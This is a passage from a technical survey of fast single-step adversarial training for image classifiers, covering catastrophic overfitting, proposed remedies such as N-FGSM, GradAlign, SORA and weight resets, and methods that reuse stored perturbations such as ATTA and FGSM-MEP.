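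Between two consecutive checkpoints, the current network's accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while its clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged network's accuracy under PGD-10 stayed at 44–46%. Finer measurements showed that the main fall took only 75 batches. In the 200 to 300 batches before that fall, the cosine between the training attack and a PGD attack declined from 0.79 to 0.32. Teymourian and colleagues measured a shorter warning period, but they also found that the attack's direction deteriorates before robustness does.

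Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the training attack at each point. Along 12 such paths, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level. On the paths that ended at a collapsed network, accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 69–77% of its starting value. Pan concludes that the training loss is nearly the same for a robust network and a collapsed one. Random noise in the updates can therefore move the weights toward collapse, with no gradient to reverse the change.

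If the drift is random, averaging the weights should cancel much of it, and resetting the network to the average should restore its robustness. Published training curves partly support this. In 11 CIFAR-10 runs where the network collapsed, the averaged network never collapsed in seven and collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in the other four. But on CIFAR-100, the averaged network eventually collapsed in all nine runs for which Pan could recover the curves. Resets worked for a method with extra penalties, but with plain FGSM accuracy was only 38.3%, no better than using the averaged network without resets.

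Pan attributes the failure on plain FGSM to a persistent bias in the drift of the weights, which pulls the average along. Something must be pushing the weights in a consistent direction, which random noise would not do. This weakens the account, because Pan measured the drift on plain FGSM.

The flat training loss is also less conclusive than it looks. The training used label smoothing of 0.4, which trains the network to spread part of its confidence over the wrong classes. With ten classes, the smoothed loss cannot fall much below 1.4, while random guessing gives 2.3. A 7.5% change could therefore be a noticeable part of the range between them.

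Pan also tracked 1,000 validation images individually. About 16% of the images that were robust at the start became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the typical image. The network had tended to classify these images correctly by only a small margin. In a second, independently trained network, images became vulnerable in a similar order. Huang and colleagues had found that training subsets with large gradients collapse first. The two results are compatible, since cross-entropy tends to have larger gradients when the network is less sure of the right answer.

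### How far the accounts agree

All three accounts are consistent with a loss of local linearity, and they partly describe different aspects of the same event. Epsilon overfitting is about where the loss becomes low, the trigger account is about what information the network uses there, and weight drift is about the path the weights take during training.

These explanations differ on whether the collapse lowers the training loss. If the network has found a trigger or learned the step size, its loss on FGSM images should fall, and further updates should reinforce the change. Random drift in the weights would not be reinforced in this way. For plain FGSM, the evidence favours reinforcement, since accuracy on FGSM images doubled in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run and the drift in Pan's runs had a persistent direction. Random drift may still play a larger part in methods whose extra penalties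 suppress this reinforcement.

The accounts also differ on whether the damage is concentrated in a few weights. Zhao and colleagues prevented the collapse by restraining outlying weights. Pan tried to repair a collapsed network by restoring the layers that had changed most, about 20% of the total, to their earlier values. This raised accuracy under PGD-10 only from 4.3% to 13.3%, far below the 40.9% before the collapse. Both results can hold if the outlying weights are scattered across many layers, but they make it unlikely that changes in only a few layers cause a deep network to collapse.

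None of the accounts gives a formula for the budget at which a new network or dataset will collapse, so developers still have to check for collapse during training. Wong and colleagues found that running a five-step PGD attack on one minibatch of training images at the end of each epoch was enough to detect it. The choice of attack matters, because Pan measured 86% accuracy under a three-step attack with steps of 2/255 on a network whose accuracy had already collapsed under a ten-step attack.

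### Catastrophic and robust overfitting

Catastrophic overfitting takes robust accuracy to nearly zero on both training and test images. It differs from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images declines gradually as training continues, while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. Robust overfitting also occurs in multi-step training, as in Cheng and colleagues' 200-epoch PGD-10 runs.

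Preventing sudden collapse does not prevent robust overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained networks with FGSM and GradAlign for 30 to 250 epochs. Longer training slightly reduced robust accuracy on test images, as in robust overfitting, but they saw no sudden collapse in runs of up to 200 epochs.

The two failures may still share a mechanism. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) links both to the loss of features that help the network recognise several classes. The network loses these features gradually in robust overfitting and loses almost all of them in catastrophic overfitting. This is a correlation, so the network might lose the features because it has stopped resisting attacks.

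## Preventing collapse without adding attack steps

FGSM-RS can still collapse at larger perturbation budgets and on unfamiliar datasets. Extra attack steps make a collapse less likely, but each one adds another pass. Researchers have therefore tried keeping the single step and changing the noise, the loss function, the direction or size of the step, or the weights. Most of these remedies work on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, so the important differences are how much computation they add, how large a budget they work at, and whether their settings carry over to a new dataset. If a method needs several trial runs on every dataset, those runs can take as much computation as the method saves.

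### Larger noise and no clipping

In FGSM-RS, the noise and the gradient step share the same budget. If the budget is 8/255 and the noise has already raised a pixel value by 6/255, a gradient step in the same direction can add only 2/255 before clipping removes the rest.

In 2022, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, in *Make Some Noise*, proposed treating the noise as data augmentation, like the random crops and flips that most training already includes. The noisy image becomes the starting image, and the attack gets its full budget around it. Their method, N-FGSM, is

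$$x_{\text{adv}} = x+\eta+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big),\qquad \eta\sim\text{Uniform}\big([-k,k]^d\big)$$

with k = 2ε and α = ε as the recommended settings. At a budget of 8/255, the noise changes a pixel value by up to 16/255 and the step by another 8/255, so a training image can differ from the original by three times the budget. The attack at test time still has a budget of 8/255. N-FGSM needs two passes per minibatch, the same as FGSM-RS.

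De Jorge and colleagues examined the two changes separately on CIFAR-10. At 8/255, clipping around the original image lowered robust accuracy, and lowered it further as the noise grew. Clipping removed part of the gradient step and left perturbations closer to random noise. Without clipping, whether training collapsed depended on the amount of noise, and larger budgets needed noise well beyond ε to prevent collapse.

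With the recommended settings, N-FGSM did not collapse at any budget up to 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, or up to 12/255 on SVHN. FGSM-RS failed at 8/255 on both CIFAR datasets in the same experiments, although Andriushchenko and Flammarion had trained it successfully up to 9/255 on CIFAR-10. The budget at which a method fails evidently varies slightly with the set-up.

The extra noise lowers clean accuracy somewhat. When Teymourian and colleagues trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, N-FGSM scored 79.1% on clean images, compared with 82.6% for FGSM-RS, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 1.5 points higher.

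The recommended settings also fail on some data. On PathMNIST, a set of small images of colorectal tissue, N-FGSM reached 18.8% accuracy under PGD-10 but only 1.9% under AutoAttack. Halving the gradient step raised the PGD-10 accuracy to 37.1%. The same change on CIFAR-10 lowered it from 48.7% to 39.8%, so neither setting suits both datasets.

### Penalties on curvature

A single step fails when the loss curves too sharply within the budget, and a trainer can penalise that curvature directly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did so with GradAlign, which adds a term to the ordinary loss on the attacked image:

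$$L(\theta,x+\delta,y)+\lambda\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

The penalty is one minus the gradient alignment, multiplied by a weight λ. It does not depend on the length of the gradients, so the network cannot reduce it just by making every gradient smaller.

The penalty slows training because it contains gradients. Updating the weights requires differentiating those gradients, which means running backpropagation through an earlier backpropagation. With this double backpropagation, training took about three times as long as plain FGSM. FGSM uses two passes per weight update, so training with the penalty takes as long as about six passes, the same as PGD-5.

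With GradAlign, Andriushchenko and Flammarion got stable training at every budget they tried up to 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and 12/255 on SVHN. Additional runs at 24/255 and 32/255 did not collapse either. Clean accuracy matched that of PGD-10 training. GradAlign also stopped PGD-2 training from collapsing at 16/255, so it can stabilize training with a short multi-step attack as well as a single-step one.

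The best λ depends on the perturbation size and the dataset. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 0.03 at 1/255 to 0.2 at 8/255 and 2.0 at 16/255. On SVHN it was 2.5 at 8/255, more than twelve times the CIFAR-10 value. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used the test sets to search for good values at 8/255 and 16/255, and interpolated the rest. A developer with a new dataset would have to repeat the search, and each run takes three times as long as FGSM training.

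Teymourian and colleagues tried five values of GradAlign's regularization weight on PathMNIST, from 0.2 to 1.0, and the best result was 8.7% accuracy under PGD-10. They concluded that GradAlign fails on PathMNIST at any setting. But GradAlign had needed a weight of 2.5 on SVHN, so they may not have tried large enough values.

ELLE, which Rocamora and colleagues introduced in 2024, detects curvature without using gradients. It draws two random points x_a and x_b within the budget and a third point x_c on the line between them:

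$$x_c=(1-t)\,x_a+t\,x_b,\qquad E=\Big|L(x_c)-(1-t)\,L(x_a)-t\,L(x_b)\Big|^2$$

where t is a random number between 0 and 1. If the loss is linear, its value at x_c is exactly the weighted average of its values at the other two points, and E is zero. The penalty contains only loss values, so ordinary backpropagation is enough. The three extra images still have to go through the network. In *SORA*, ELLE took twice as long to train as a two-pass method and used three times the memory.

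Teymourian and colleagues describe ELLE as effective for large perturbations and long schedules, but their tests on colour images used perturbations of 8/255. At that size, ELLE was stable on three kinds of 18-layer network. On a wide 28-layer network, the penalty could reach around 10²⁰, and the resulting overflow ruined some runs. Average AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 16.9%, with a spread of 17.3 points between runs.

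They also argue that ELLE needs a different λ for each dataset, but their results suggest otherwise, at least for 18-layer networks. With λ = 4,000, ELLE scored 44.3% on CIFAR-10 and 43.1% on PathMNIST under PGD-10, both within about a point of the best results from the whole search (45.1% and 44.2%).

### Penalties on the outputs

Other methods leave the loss surface alone and restrict how far an attack may move the network's outputs. NuAT, from Sriramanan and colleagues (2021), treats the outputs for a whole minibatch as a matrix with one row per image, and penalises the difference between the clean and attacked versions:

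$$L\big(f(X),Y\big)+\lambda\,\big\|f(X_{\text{adv}})-f(X)\big\|_*$$

The nuclear norm, written with a star, is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how large the differences are in each independent direction. NuAT uses this penalty both to make the attack and to train the network. The penalty requires outputs for both clean and attacked images, and *SORA* counts four forward and two backward passes per minibatch, compared with two of each for FGSM.

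NuAT's results varied widely between networks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it reached 45.9% under AutoAttack with a pre-activation 18-layer residual network, almost level with PGD-10 training at 46.2%. But it averaged only 18.6% on the standard 18-layer version, which differs mainly in the order of operations inside each block, and 7.1% on the wide network. NuAT can still work on a standard 18-layer network, since the benchmark results that Pan reproduces include 50.1% with a longer schedule.

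The number of classes matters too. The usual λ of 4 suits datasets with about ten classes, but training broke down on datasets with more, so Teymourian and colleagues had to lower λ to 1. In the benchmark, NuAT fell to 14.4% on CIFAR-100, about half the score of the best fast methods.

AAER, from Lin and colleagues, penalises abnormal adversarial examples, whose loss fell during the gradient step instead of rising. For a minibatch of m images, n of them abnormal, the penalty is

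$$\lambda_1\,\frac{n}{m}\,\Big(\lambda_2\,A+\lambda_3\,\max(B_{\text{abn}}-B_{\text{norm}},\,0)\Big)$$

where A is the average drop in loss on the abnormal examples. B is the average squared change in the outputs over the step, computed separately for abnormal and normal examples. FGSM training already computes all the outputs involved, so AAER adds no passes.

AAER has no effect when no example is abnormal, because its penalty is then zero, and this seems to happen often. Teymourian and colleagues tested N-FGSM with and without AAER. On TissueMNIST, a set of kidney-cell images on which N-FGSM does not collapse, adding AAER changed the AutoAttack scores of three 18-layer networks by at most 0.01 points. On PathMNIST, N-FGSM collapses, and adding AAER did not prevent this, as both versions scored 1.9% under AutoAttack.

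Its three weights also make it awkward to tune. Of ten combinations tried on PathMNIST, the best reached 32.6% accuracy under PGD-10. Six others scored 18.6% on both clean and attacked images because the network always predicted the most common class.

### Changing the direction of the step

ZeroGrad, from Golgooni and colleagues, leaves a pixel value where it is if its gradient is nearly zero:

$$\delta_i=\begin{cases}\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}(g_i) & \text{if } |g_i|>\tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

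A setting q between 0 and 1 determines the threshold τ. The step size α is twice the budget, and the attack starts from random noise.

Teymourian and colleagues point out that moving such a value raises the loss so little that slight downward curvature can cancel the increase. Dropping these entries barely weakens the attack and requires no extra pass.

De Jorge and colleagues found that ZeroGrad avoided collapse at every budget they tested, up to 16/255 on the CIFAR datasets, but only after choosing q separately for each dataset and budget. It was less robust than N-FGSM and GradAlign, especially at large budgets. With the q recommended for CIFAR-10, ZeroGrad collapsed on the wide network in *SORA* and scored 0% under AutoAttack. None of five values of q worked on PathMNIST, where the best result was 16.4% under PGD-10.

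Golgooni and colleagues also proposed MultiGrad, which has no threshold. It computes the gradient from three random starting points and changes only the pixel values whose gradients have the same sign at all three. Each minibatch takes about four passes, three for the attack and one for the weights. In Teymourian and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, MultiGrad avoided collapse at 12/255, with 36.7% accuracy under PGD-10, but ended at 0% at 16/255. PGD-3 also takes four passes, but uses the extra gradients to take more attack steps.

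Adaptive-norm training, a method from 2025, treats small gradient entries more gradually by changing the shape of the budget during training. The usual ℓ∞ budget is a cube around the image, and FGSM always moves towards one of its corners. An ℓp budget limits the sum of the pixel changes raised to the power p, which rounds off the corners. If the loss is linear, the worst perturbation of ℓp length r is

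$$\delta_i = r\cdot\operatorname{sign}(g_i)\,\frac{|g_i|^{\,s-1}}{\|g\|_s^{\,s-1}},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1s=1$$

As p grows towards infinity, s approaches 1 and the formula becomes FGSM, which ignores the size of g_i. At p = 2, every pixel value moves in proportion to its gradient. Between these extremes, values with small gradients move less than the others, whereas ZeroGrad does not move them at all. The step uses the same single gradient as FGSM. But the attack at test time is still bounded in ℓ∞, so a norm too far from ℓ∞ would train the network on perturbations unlike those it will face.

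### Setting the step size from the last update

Training can also adapt the step size. Kim and colleagues (2020) divided the FGSM step into equal fractions, ran the network at each resulting point and trained on the one that gave the lowest accuracy. Each point needs its own forward pass. De Jorge and colleagues found that training with this method still collapsed in some settings.

SORA estimates a suitable step from gradients that training computes anyway. Let g be the gradient at the noisy starting image and p its sign. Along the direction of the attack, the loss is approximately

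$$L(x+\alpha p)\approx L(x)+\alpha\,\|g\|_1+\tfrac12\,\alpha^2\,p^{\top}Hp$$

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute gradient entries and H is the Hessian. If the curvature is negative, the loss peaks at α* = −‖g‖₁ / (pᵀHp), and a longer step overshoots.

Computing H for a deep network is far too expensive. However, the weight update already runs backpropagation from the attacked image, and continuing it to the pixels gives a second image gradient, g′ ≈ g + αHp. Free-m gets its attack steps from the same extension. Multiplying by p and substituting gives

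$$\alpha^{*}=\frac{\alpha}{1-r},\qquad r=\frac{p\cdot g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

The ratio r is the slope of the loss at the end of the step divided by the slope at the start. If r = 0, the step landed on the peak and α* equals α. If r = −1, the loss was falling as steeply at the end as it was rising at the start, so α* is half of α. If r is 1 or more, the loss has no peak in this direction and the longest permitted step is best.

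For each minibatch, *SORA* turns this into the following procedure:

1. Add uniform noise within ±ε and compute g at the noisy image.
2. For every pixel value, draw a separate step size between 0 and the current α*, and move the value by that amount in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Clip the result to valid pixel values, but not to the budget.
4. Run one pass on the attacked image to obtain the weight gradient and g′, and update the weights.
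5. Set α* for the next minibatch to α₀/(1 − v) or α_max, whichever is smaller, where v is a running average of r. If v is 1 or more, use α_max.
6. Update v with the new measurement: v ← (1 − β)v + βr.

The settings are α₀ = 0.02, β = 0.05 and α_max = 2ε. SORA needs two passes, like FGSM-RS. Its step size is always slightly out of date because it comes from earlier minibatches and weights, but the weights and the running average both change slowly.

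In the derivation, the numerator is the step that the attack actually took, but SORA replaces it with a constant. With this change, the formula shortens the steps as the slope begins to flatten, but it no longer estimates where the loss peaks. At a budget of 8/255, the steps start to shorten when v falls below about 0.68, and at v = 0 the longest step is about 5/255.

On CIFAR-10, α* stayed at its maximum of 2ε for all but a few early minibatches. A random step between 0 and 2ε is the same as an FGSM step of ε plus uniform noise within ±ε. SORA on CIFAR-10 is therefore close to N-FGSM, except that it adds part of the noise after computing the gradient. Their AutoAttack scores at 8/255 are correspondingly close, at 43.8% for SORA and 44.0% for N-FGSM.

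Neither SORA nor N-FGSM collapsed in Teymourian and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs at larger perturbation budgets. At 16/255, SORA was more accurate than N-FGSM on clean images (67.7% versus 61.2%) but less accurate under PGD-10 (27.1% versus 29.2%).

On PathMNIST, where the step size changed constantly, the adaptive rule made a large difference. SORA reached 84.9% accuracy on clean images and 35.5% under AutoAttack, compared with 74.9% and 1.9% for N-FGSM. Removing the rule did by far the most damage in the ablation study. Clamping the step size lowered accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.6% to 34.1%.

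Teymourian and colleagues present SORA as the only fast method that matches or beats the best results everywhere with the same fixed settings. Their PathMNIST result is weak evidence for this because they chose α₀ and β on that dataset. The choice of α₀ mattered, since raising it from 0.02 to 0.05 there cut accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.6% to 19.9%.

Results are mixed on the datasets used without tuning, which give a fairer test. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SORA scored 18.6% under AutoAttack and N-FGSM 15.5%, in single runs. On TissueMNIST, with a budget of 3/255, SORA was about a point behind N-FGSM on the pre-activation network. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of reduced-size photographs, SORA scored 14.3% with a wide network and N-FGSM 16.6%. SORA avoided a complete collapse in all these cases, which few other single-step methods did.

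### Removing label information

LIET (Pan et al., ICCV 2025) removes label information from the perturbation so that the network cannot use label leaking as a shortcut.

In the benchmark results that Pan reproduces, LIET scored 50.0% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, 26.6% on CIFAR-100 and 19.9% on Tiny-ImageNet, all at 8/255. It was the best of the published fast methods on the two harder datasets and 0.1 points behind NuAT on CIFAR-10. LIET is notable mainly for its consistency, since NuAT scored only slightly more than half as much on each of the harder datasets and AAER scored less than half as much on Tiny-ImageNet. It isn't clear from these scores how much of LIET's success comes from removing the labels, because the methods also differ in other ways.

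### Resetting the weights

Pan's 2026 method reverses the collapse after it begins. The program keeps a running average of the weights, which moves 0.05% of the way toward the current weights at every update. At the end of each epoch, it measures accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 validation images. If accuracy has fallen more than 8 points below its best value so far, the program replaces the current weights with the average. It does this at most five times, waiting at least three epochs between resets.

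The threshold is based on observed drops in accuracy. Over 600 epochs of healthy training, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while the first bad epoch of every collapse showed a drop of at least 9.6 points. Detecting a collapse promptly is critical. In two runs that were identical up to epoch 18, a threshold of 8 points caught the collapse immediately, and the network finished at 50.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. With a threshold of 10 points, detection came one epoch later, when the average had already absorbed some of the damage, and the network finished at 7.9%.

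Resets cannot fix plain FGSM because its average also deteriorates, so Pan combined them with a stronger training loss. The loss penalizes the difference between clean and attacked outputs in two ways, with NuAT's nuclear norm for the whole minibatch and a squared difference for each image. This takes three forward computations per minibatch. A run lasted 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 for the strongest two-pass methods and about 2 for PGD training. The validation attack runs ten steps on 1,000 images, which takes roughly a tenth of the passes in a two-pass training epoch, though the benchmark runs the same check for every method to select the final network.

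The combined method scored 50.5% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, 27.2% on CIFAR-100 and 20.5% on Tiny-ImageNet, about half a point above LIET on each. It also matched or slightly exceeded multi-step training with weight averaging. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets and none of four collapsed with them, but four runs are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 53% with resets.

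The resets account for little of the accuracy. They occurred in only one of the four CIFAR-10 runs and in none of the main runs on the other datasets, where the training loss alone produced the scores. That loss needs tuning for each dataset. The nuclear-norm weight was 4.0 for CIFAR-10, 1.25 for CIFAR-100 and 1.0 for Tiny-ImageNet, and using 4.0 on CIFAR-100 reduced robust accuracy to 11.2%. Pan compared these settings by their AutoAttack scores, and doing so may slightly inflate the half-point lead over LIET.

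The validation check can also miss a collapse. In one run, accuracy under PGD-10 stayed high on the validation images while robustness on the test images disappeared, so no reset rule based on validation accuracy would have caught it.

### When tuning uses up the saving

Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings for six of these methods on PathMNIST. The table gives percentage accuracy under PGD-10 at 8/255 for the recommended settings (averaged over three runs) and for the best settings found.

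| Method | Settings tried | Recommended | Best found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | 5 | 0.8 | 8.7 |
| ZeroGrad | 5 | 5.7 | 16.4 |
| N-FGSM | 7 | 18.8 | 37.1 |
| AAER | 10 | 23.8 | 32.6 |
| ELLE | 6 | 40.5 | 44.2 |
| SORA | 27 | 43.6 | 46.9 |

PGD-2 scored 47.5% on the same dataset with no search over settings, higher than the best result for any of the six methods. It takes three passes per minibatch instead of two. Training a two-pass method twice, once to find that it fails and once with better settings, takes four passes per minibatch in total, more than a single PGD-2 run. Five attempts take ten, nearly as many as the eleven for a single PGD-10 run, which scored 54.5%.

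On an unfamiliar dataset, adding one attack step is usually a better use of computation than searching for the right penalty or threshold. Single-step remedies make more sense when good settings are already known, especially at large perturbation budgets. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, PGD-2 also becomes unreliable, while N-FGSM and SORA train stably with a third less computation.

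## Starting the attack from stored perturbations

PGD training computes each image's perturbation from scratch in every epoch and discards it after one weight update. But the weights change only moderately between epochs, so a perturbation that fooled the network last time usually still partly fools it. If the trainer stores that perturbation and adds one new step to it each epoch, the attack builds up over several epochs while each minibatch needs only one step. Training then takes two passes per minibatch, the same as FGSM-RS.

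Free-m also reuses perturbations, but it carries them from one minibatch to the unrelated images in the next. A stored perturbation goes back to its own image an epoch later, so the method doesn't need to replay minibatches. This makes the starting point much older than in Free-m. On CIFAR-10, with minibatches of 128 images, about 390 weight updates separate two visits to the same image. The newest attack step still always uses the current weights.

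### How long a perturbation stays useful

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how well perturbations transfer between epochs. They trained a network with PGD-10 and saved copies from the three epochs before the last. They attacked each copy, applied the same perturbations to the final network, and compared the errors and loss on the two networks. The error ratio and the loss ratio were both above 0.93 for every copy, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10. Perturbations made on separately trained networks transferred less well.

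They also built up an attack by taking one step against each successive copy of the network. On CIFAR-10, ten epochs of single steps raised the final network's loss by the same amount as 12 steps of ordinary PGD. On MNIST, 40 epochs of single steps matched 35 steps of ordinary PGD. A step taken several epochs earlier was therefore about as effective as a new one.

### ATTA and the problem of moving images

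Zheng and colleagues used this in a training method called ATTA-k, which takes k new steps per epoch from the stored perturbation. The main obstacle was data augmentation. CIFAR-10 training usually adds a 4-pixel border to each 32 × 32 image, crops a random 32 × 32 window and sometimes flips it left to right. If the window moves by two pixels between epochs, every stored value is applied two pixels away from the part of the image it was computed for.

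ATTA therefore stores the perturbation on the padded 40 × 40 image. At each visit it goes through four steps:

1. Crop and flip the clean image and its perturbed copy in the same way, and record the transformation.
2. Take k attack steps from the perturbed copy, clipping to the budget around the clean image.
3. Update the weights on the result.
4. Reverse the flip and the crop, and write the new perturbation back to its place on the padded image.

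Pixels outside the window keep their older perturbation until a later window covers them.

This realignment accounts for much of ATTA's robustness. On CIFAR-10, ATTA-1 reached 51.0% robust accuracy under PGD-20 with realignment and 42.6% when it reused the stored perturbations without realigning them. Turning off augmentation gave 41.6%. The unaligned run had much higher clean accuracy than the aligned one, 91.7% compared with 85.7%, which suggests that its training attack was weak.

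The weights also change too fast early in training for old perturbations to remain useful. On CIFAR-10, ATTA discards all stored perturbations every ten epochs and starts again from a little random noise. Restarting also protects against an attack getting stuck. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which keeps one set of attack variables across batches while analysing a language model, warns that such an attack might get stuck at a local extremum during training and become useless. Its evaluations therefore start a new attack for every batch.

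### What ATTA saves

Zheng and colleagues used a wide 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of about 8/255. The table gives accuracy in per cent and training time in minutes. Robust accuracy is measured under PGD-20.

| Training | Clean | Robust | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-1 | 93.2 | 22.3 | 435 |
| PGD-10 | 87.5 | 47.1 | 2,027 |
| Free-8 | 85.5 | 47.7 | 640 |
| YOPO-5-3 | 86.4 | 48.2 | 335 |
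| ATTA-1 | 85.7 | 51.0 | 134 |
| ATTA-3 | 85.4 | 52.6 | 267 |
| ATTA-10 | 83.8 | 54.3 | 690 |

ATTA-1 trained 15 times as fast as PGD-10, but stored perturbations explain only part of the speedup. PGD-1 uses the same number of attack steps as ATTA-1 but took 3.2 times as long, mainly because ATTA ran for only 40 epochs. The remaining factor of 4.7 came from cutting the attack from ten steps to one. PGD-10's long schedule may also explain part of ATTA's lead of four to seven points, as in the comparisons with Free-8 and YOPO. The tests did not include AutoAttack.

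The gap between PGD-1 and ATTA-1 is still large, since one step per epoch gave 22.3% without stored perturbations and 51.0% with them. The gap was larger on MNIST, where PGD-1 reached 15.8% and ATTA-1 reached 96.3% in about five minutes. PGD-40 needed 66 minutes to reach 96.2%.

Within months, Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2020) also proposed spreading an iterative attack over consecutive epochs, one step in each, in *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples*. They report that their method cut training time on CIFAR-10 by up to 76% and lowered test accuracy by less than 3.8%.

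### FGSM-PGI and the consistency term

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, used stored perturbations to address catastrophic overfitting. In 110-epoch runs on CIFAR-10, they tracked how often the training perturbations made the network misclassify an image. This success rate dropped sharply at epoch 20 for FGSM and epoch 74 for FGSM-RS, and robustness disappeared at the same time. PGD-2 did not collapse. Its second step is an FGSM step from a point that is already adversarial, so they looked for an adversarial starting point that requires no extra gradient computation.

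Their method, FGSM-PGI, has three versions. The first starts from the previous minibatch's perturbations, which belong to other images. The second starts from the image's own perturbation in the previous epoch. The third, FGSM-MEP, keeps a running total m of the signs of the image's gradients over all epochs:

$$g=\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big),\qquad m\leftarrow\mu m+g$$

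$$\delta=\operatorname{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\epsilon]}(\eta+\alpha g),\qquad \eta\leftarrow\operatorname{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\epsilon]}\big(\eta+\alpha\operatorname{sign}(m)\big)$$

The network trains on δ, and the trainer stores η as the starting point for the next epoch. All three versions add a term to the loss that penalises different outputs for the starting point and the finished perturbation:

$$L(\theta,x+\delta,y)+\lambda\,\big\|f(x+\delta)-f(x+\eta)\big\|_2^2$$

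where f gives the network's outputs, η is the starting point used for δ, and λ is 10. The consistency term raised the training time of an 18-layer network from 51 to 73 minutes.

Jia and colleagues also trained networks without the term, and added it to FGSM-RS. The table shows percentage accuracy under AutoAttack at each run's best epoch.

| Starting point | Without the term | With the term |
|---|---|---|
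| Random (FGSM-RS) | 37.1 | 46.8 |
| Previous minibatch | 43.3 | 47.5 |
| Previous epoch | 43.4 | 47.9 |
| Running total (FGSM-MEP) | 44.0 | 49.0 |

Only the run with a random start and no consistency term later collapsed to 0%. With the term, stored perturbations improved on random noise by only 0.7 to 2.2 points, so most of FGSM-PGI's robustness comes from the consistency term. An image's own perturbation was also hardly better than one made for an unrelated image.

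A random start with a better step size narrows the gap without the term. In *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW*, Jia, Chen and colleagues (2023) got up to 42.4% at the last epoch from random starts, compared with 43.3% for FGSM-MEP. Their figure for ATTA, 42.8%, matches the 2022 result for the previous-epoch start, and their formula for ATTA leaves out the realignment, so the figure is weak evidence of how ATTA performs as Zheng and colleagues designed it.

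The advantage of the running total is also doubtful. Jia and colleagues set μ to 0.3. Each entry of g is +1 or −1 unless the gradient is exactly zero, and all earlier epochs together can change an entry of m by at most 0.3 + 0.09 + 0.027 + … ≈ 0.43. With a nonzero gradient, m therefore always has the same sign as g, which makes FGSM-MEP the same as the previous-epoch version. The difference of about a point between them must come from chance or from code details that the formulas omit.

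The 2022 paper also gives a proof that stored starts lead to shorter perturbations than random ones, which would fit Andriushchenko and Flammarion's account of why random starts help. But the proof assumes that the new step has a Euclidean length of at most ε, and an FGSM step of size ε is longer than that whenever it changes two or more pixel values by ε.

The combination works well. FGSM-MEP reached 49.0% accuracy under AutoAttack after 73 minutes of training, while PGD training reached 48.7% after 265 minutes. On Tiny-ImageNet, FGSM-MEP reached 17.6% in a quarter of the time that PGD training took to reach 16.0%. The PGD runs had no consistency term, so these results do not show that one step from a stored start is as good an attack as ten steps.

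### Mixing old and new perturbations

FGSM-MEP can still collapse. In *Preventing Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2024), Wang, Wang and colleagues trained a wide 34-layer network on CIFAR-100 ten times with each of several methods. FGSM-MEP collapsed in six runs, FGSM-RS in all ten, and their own method, FGSM-PCO, in none.

FGSM-PCO trains on a weighted average of the attacked image from the previous epoch, x_old, and a new one that lies two full FGSM steps further on. The weight c on the old image is the network's confidence in the true label after a single FGSM step. With s for the sign of the gradient at x_old, the average simplifies to

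$$x_{\text{train}}=c\,x_{\text{old}}+(1-c)(x_{\text{old}}+2\epsilon s)=x_{\text{old}}+2(1-c)\,\epsilon s$$

The mixture is therefore an FGSM step of variable length. At 50% confidence the step is ε. When a collapse begins, the network classifies FGSM images easily, its confidence c approaches 1, and the step shrinks until the network trains mostly on the old perturbation. SORA also shortens its steps when they stop working, but it uses the slope of the loss to detect this.

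In one test, Wang and colleagues let plain FGSM training collapse at epoch 16 and then switched to FGSM-PCO, which restored robustness. FGSM-PCO also adds its own consistency term. On CIFAR-10, the mixture without that term reached 50.7% accuracy under PGD-10, compared with 56.1% for the full method. FGSM-PCO has little advantage over FGSM-MEP when FGSM-MEP does not collapse. On CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network, FGSM-PCO was 1.2 points better under PGD-10 but 0.2 points worse under AutoAttack.

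### The memory that storage takes

A method that stores one perturbation per image needs one number for every pixel value in the training set. For CIFAR-10 that is

$$50{,}000\times(32\times32\times3)\approx 154\text{ million values},$$

or 0.61 GB at four bytes each. ATTA's padded images raise this to 0.96 GB. FGSM-MEP stores a running total as well as a perturbation, which makes 1.23 GB, close to the extra 1.1 GB that Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, measured. A modern GPU can hold that easily.

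ImageNet has about 26 times as many images, and at 224 × 224 each has 49 times as many values:

$$1.28\text{ million}\times(224\times224\times3)\approx 193\text{ billion values}$$

The perturbations take up about 770 GB at four bytes per value, and FGSM-MEP would need 1.5 TB. Rounding each value to one byte still leaves 193 GB for a single set.

For this reason, Jia and colleagues used only the previous-minibatch version on ImageNet. Storing the perturbations for ImageNet is possible, though. Zheng and colleagues trained ATTA-2 on ImageNet with one RTX 2080 Ti, a card with 11 GB of memory, so they must have kept the perturbations in main memory or on disk. The program then has to move a set of perturbations to the GPU and back for every minibatch.

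### Sharing a few perturbations among many images

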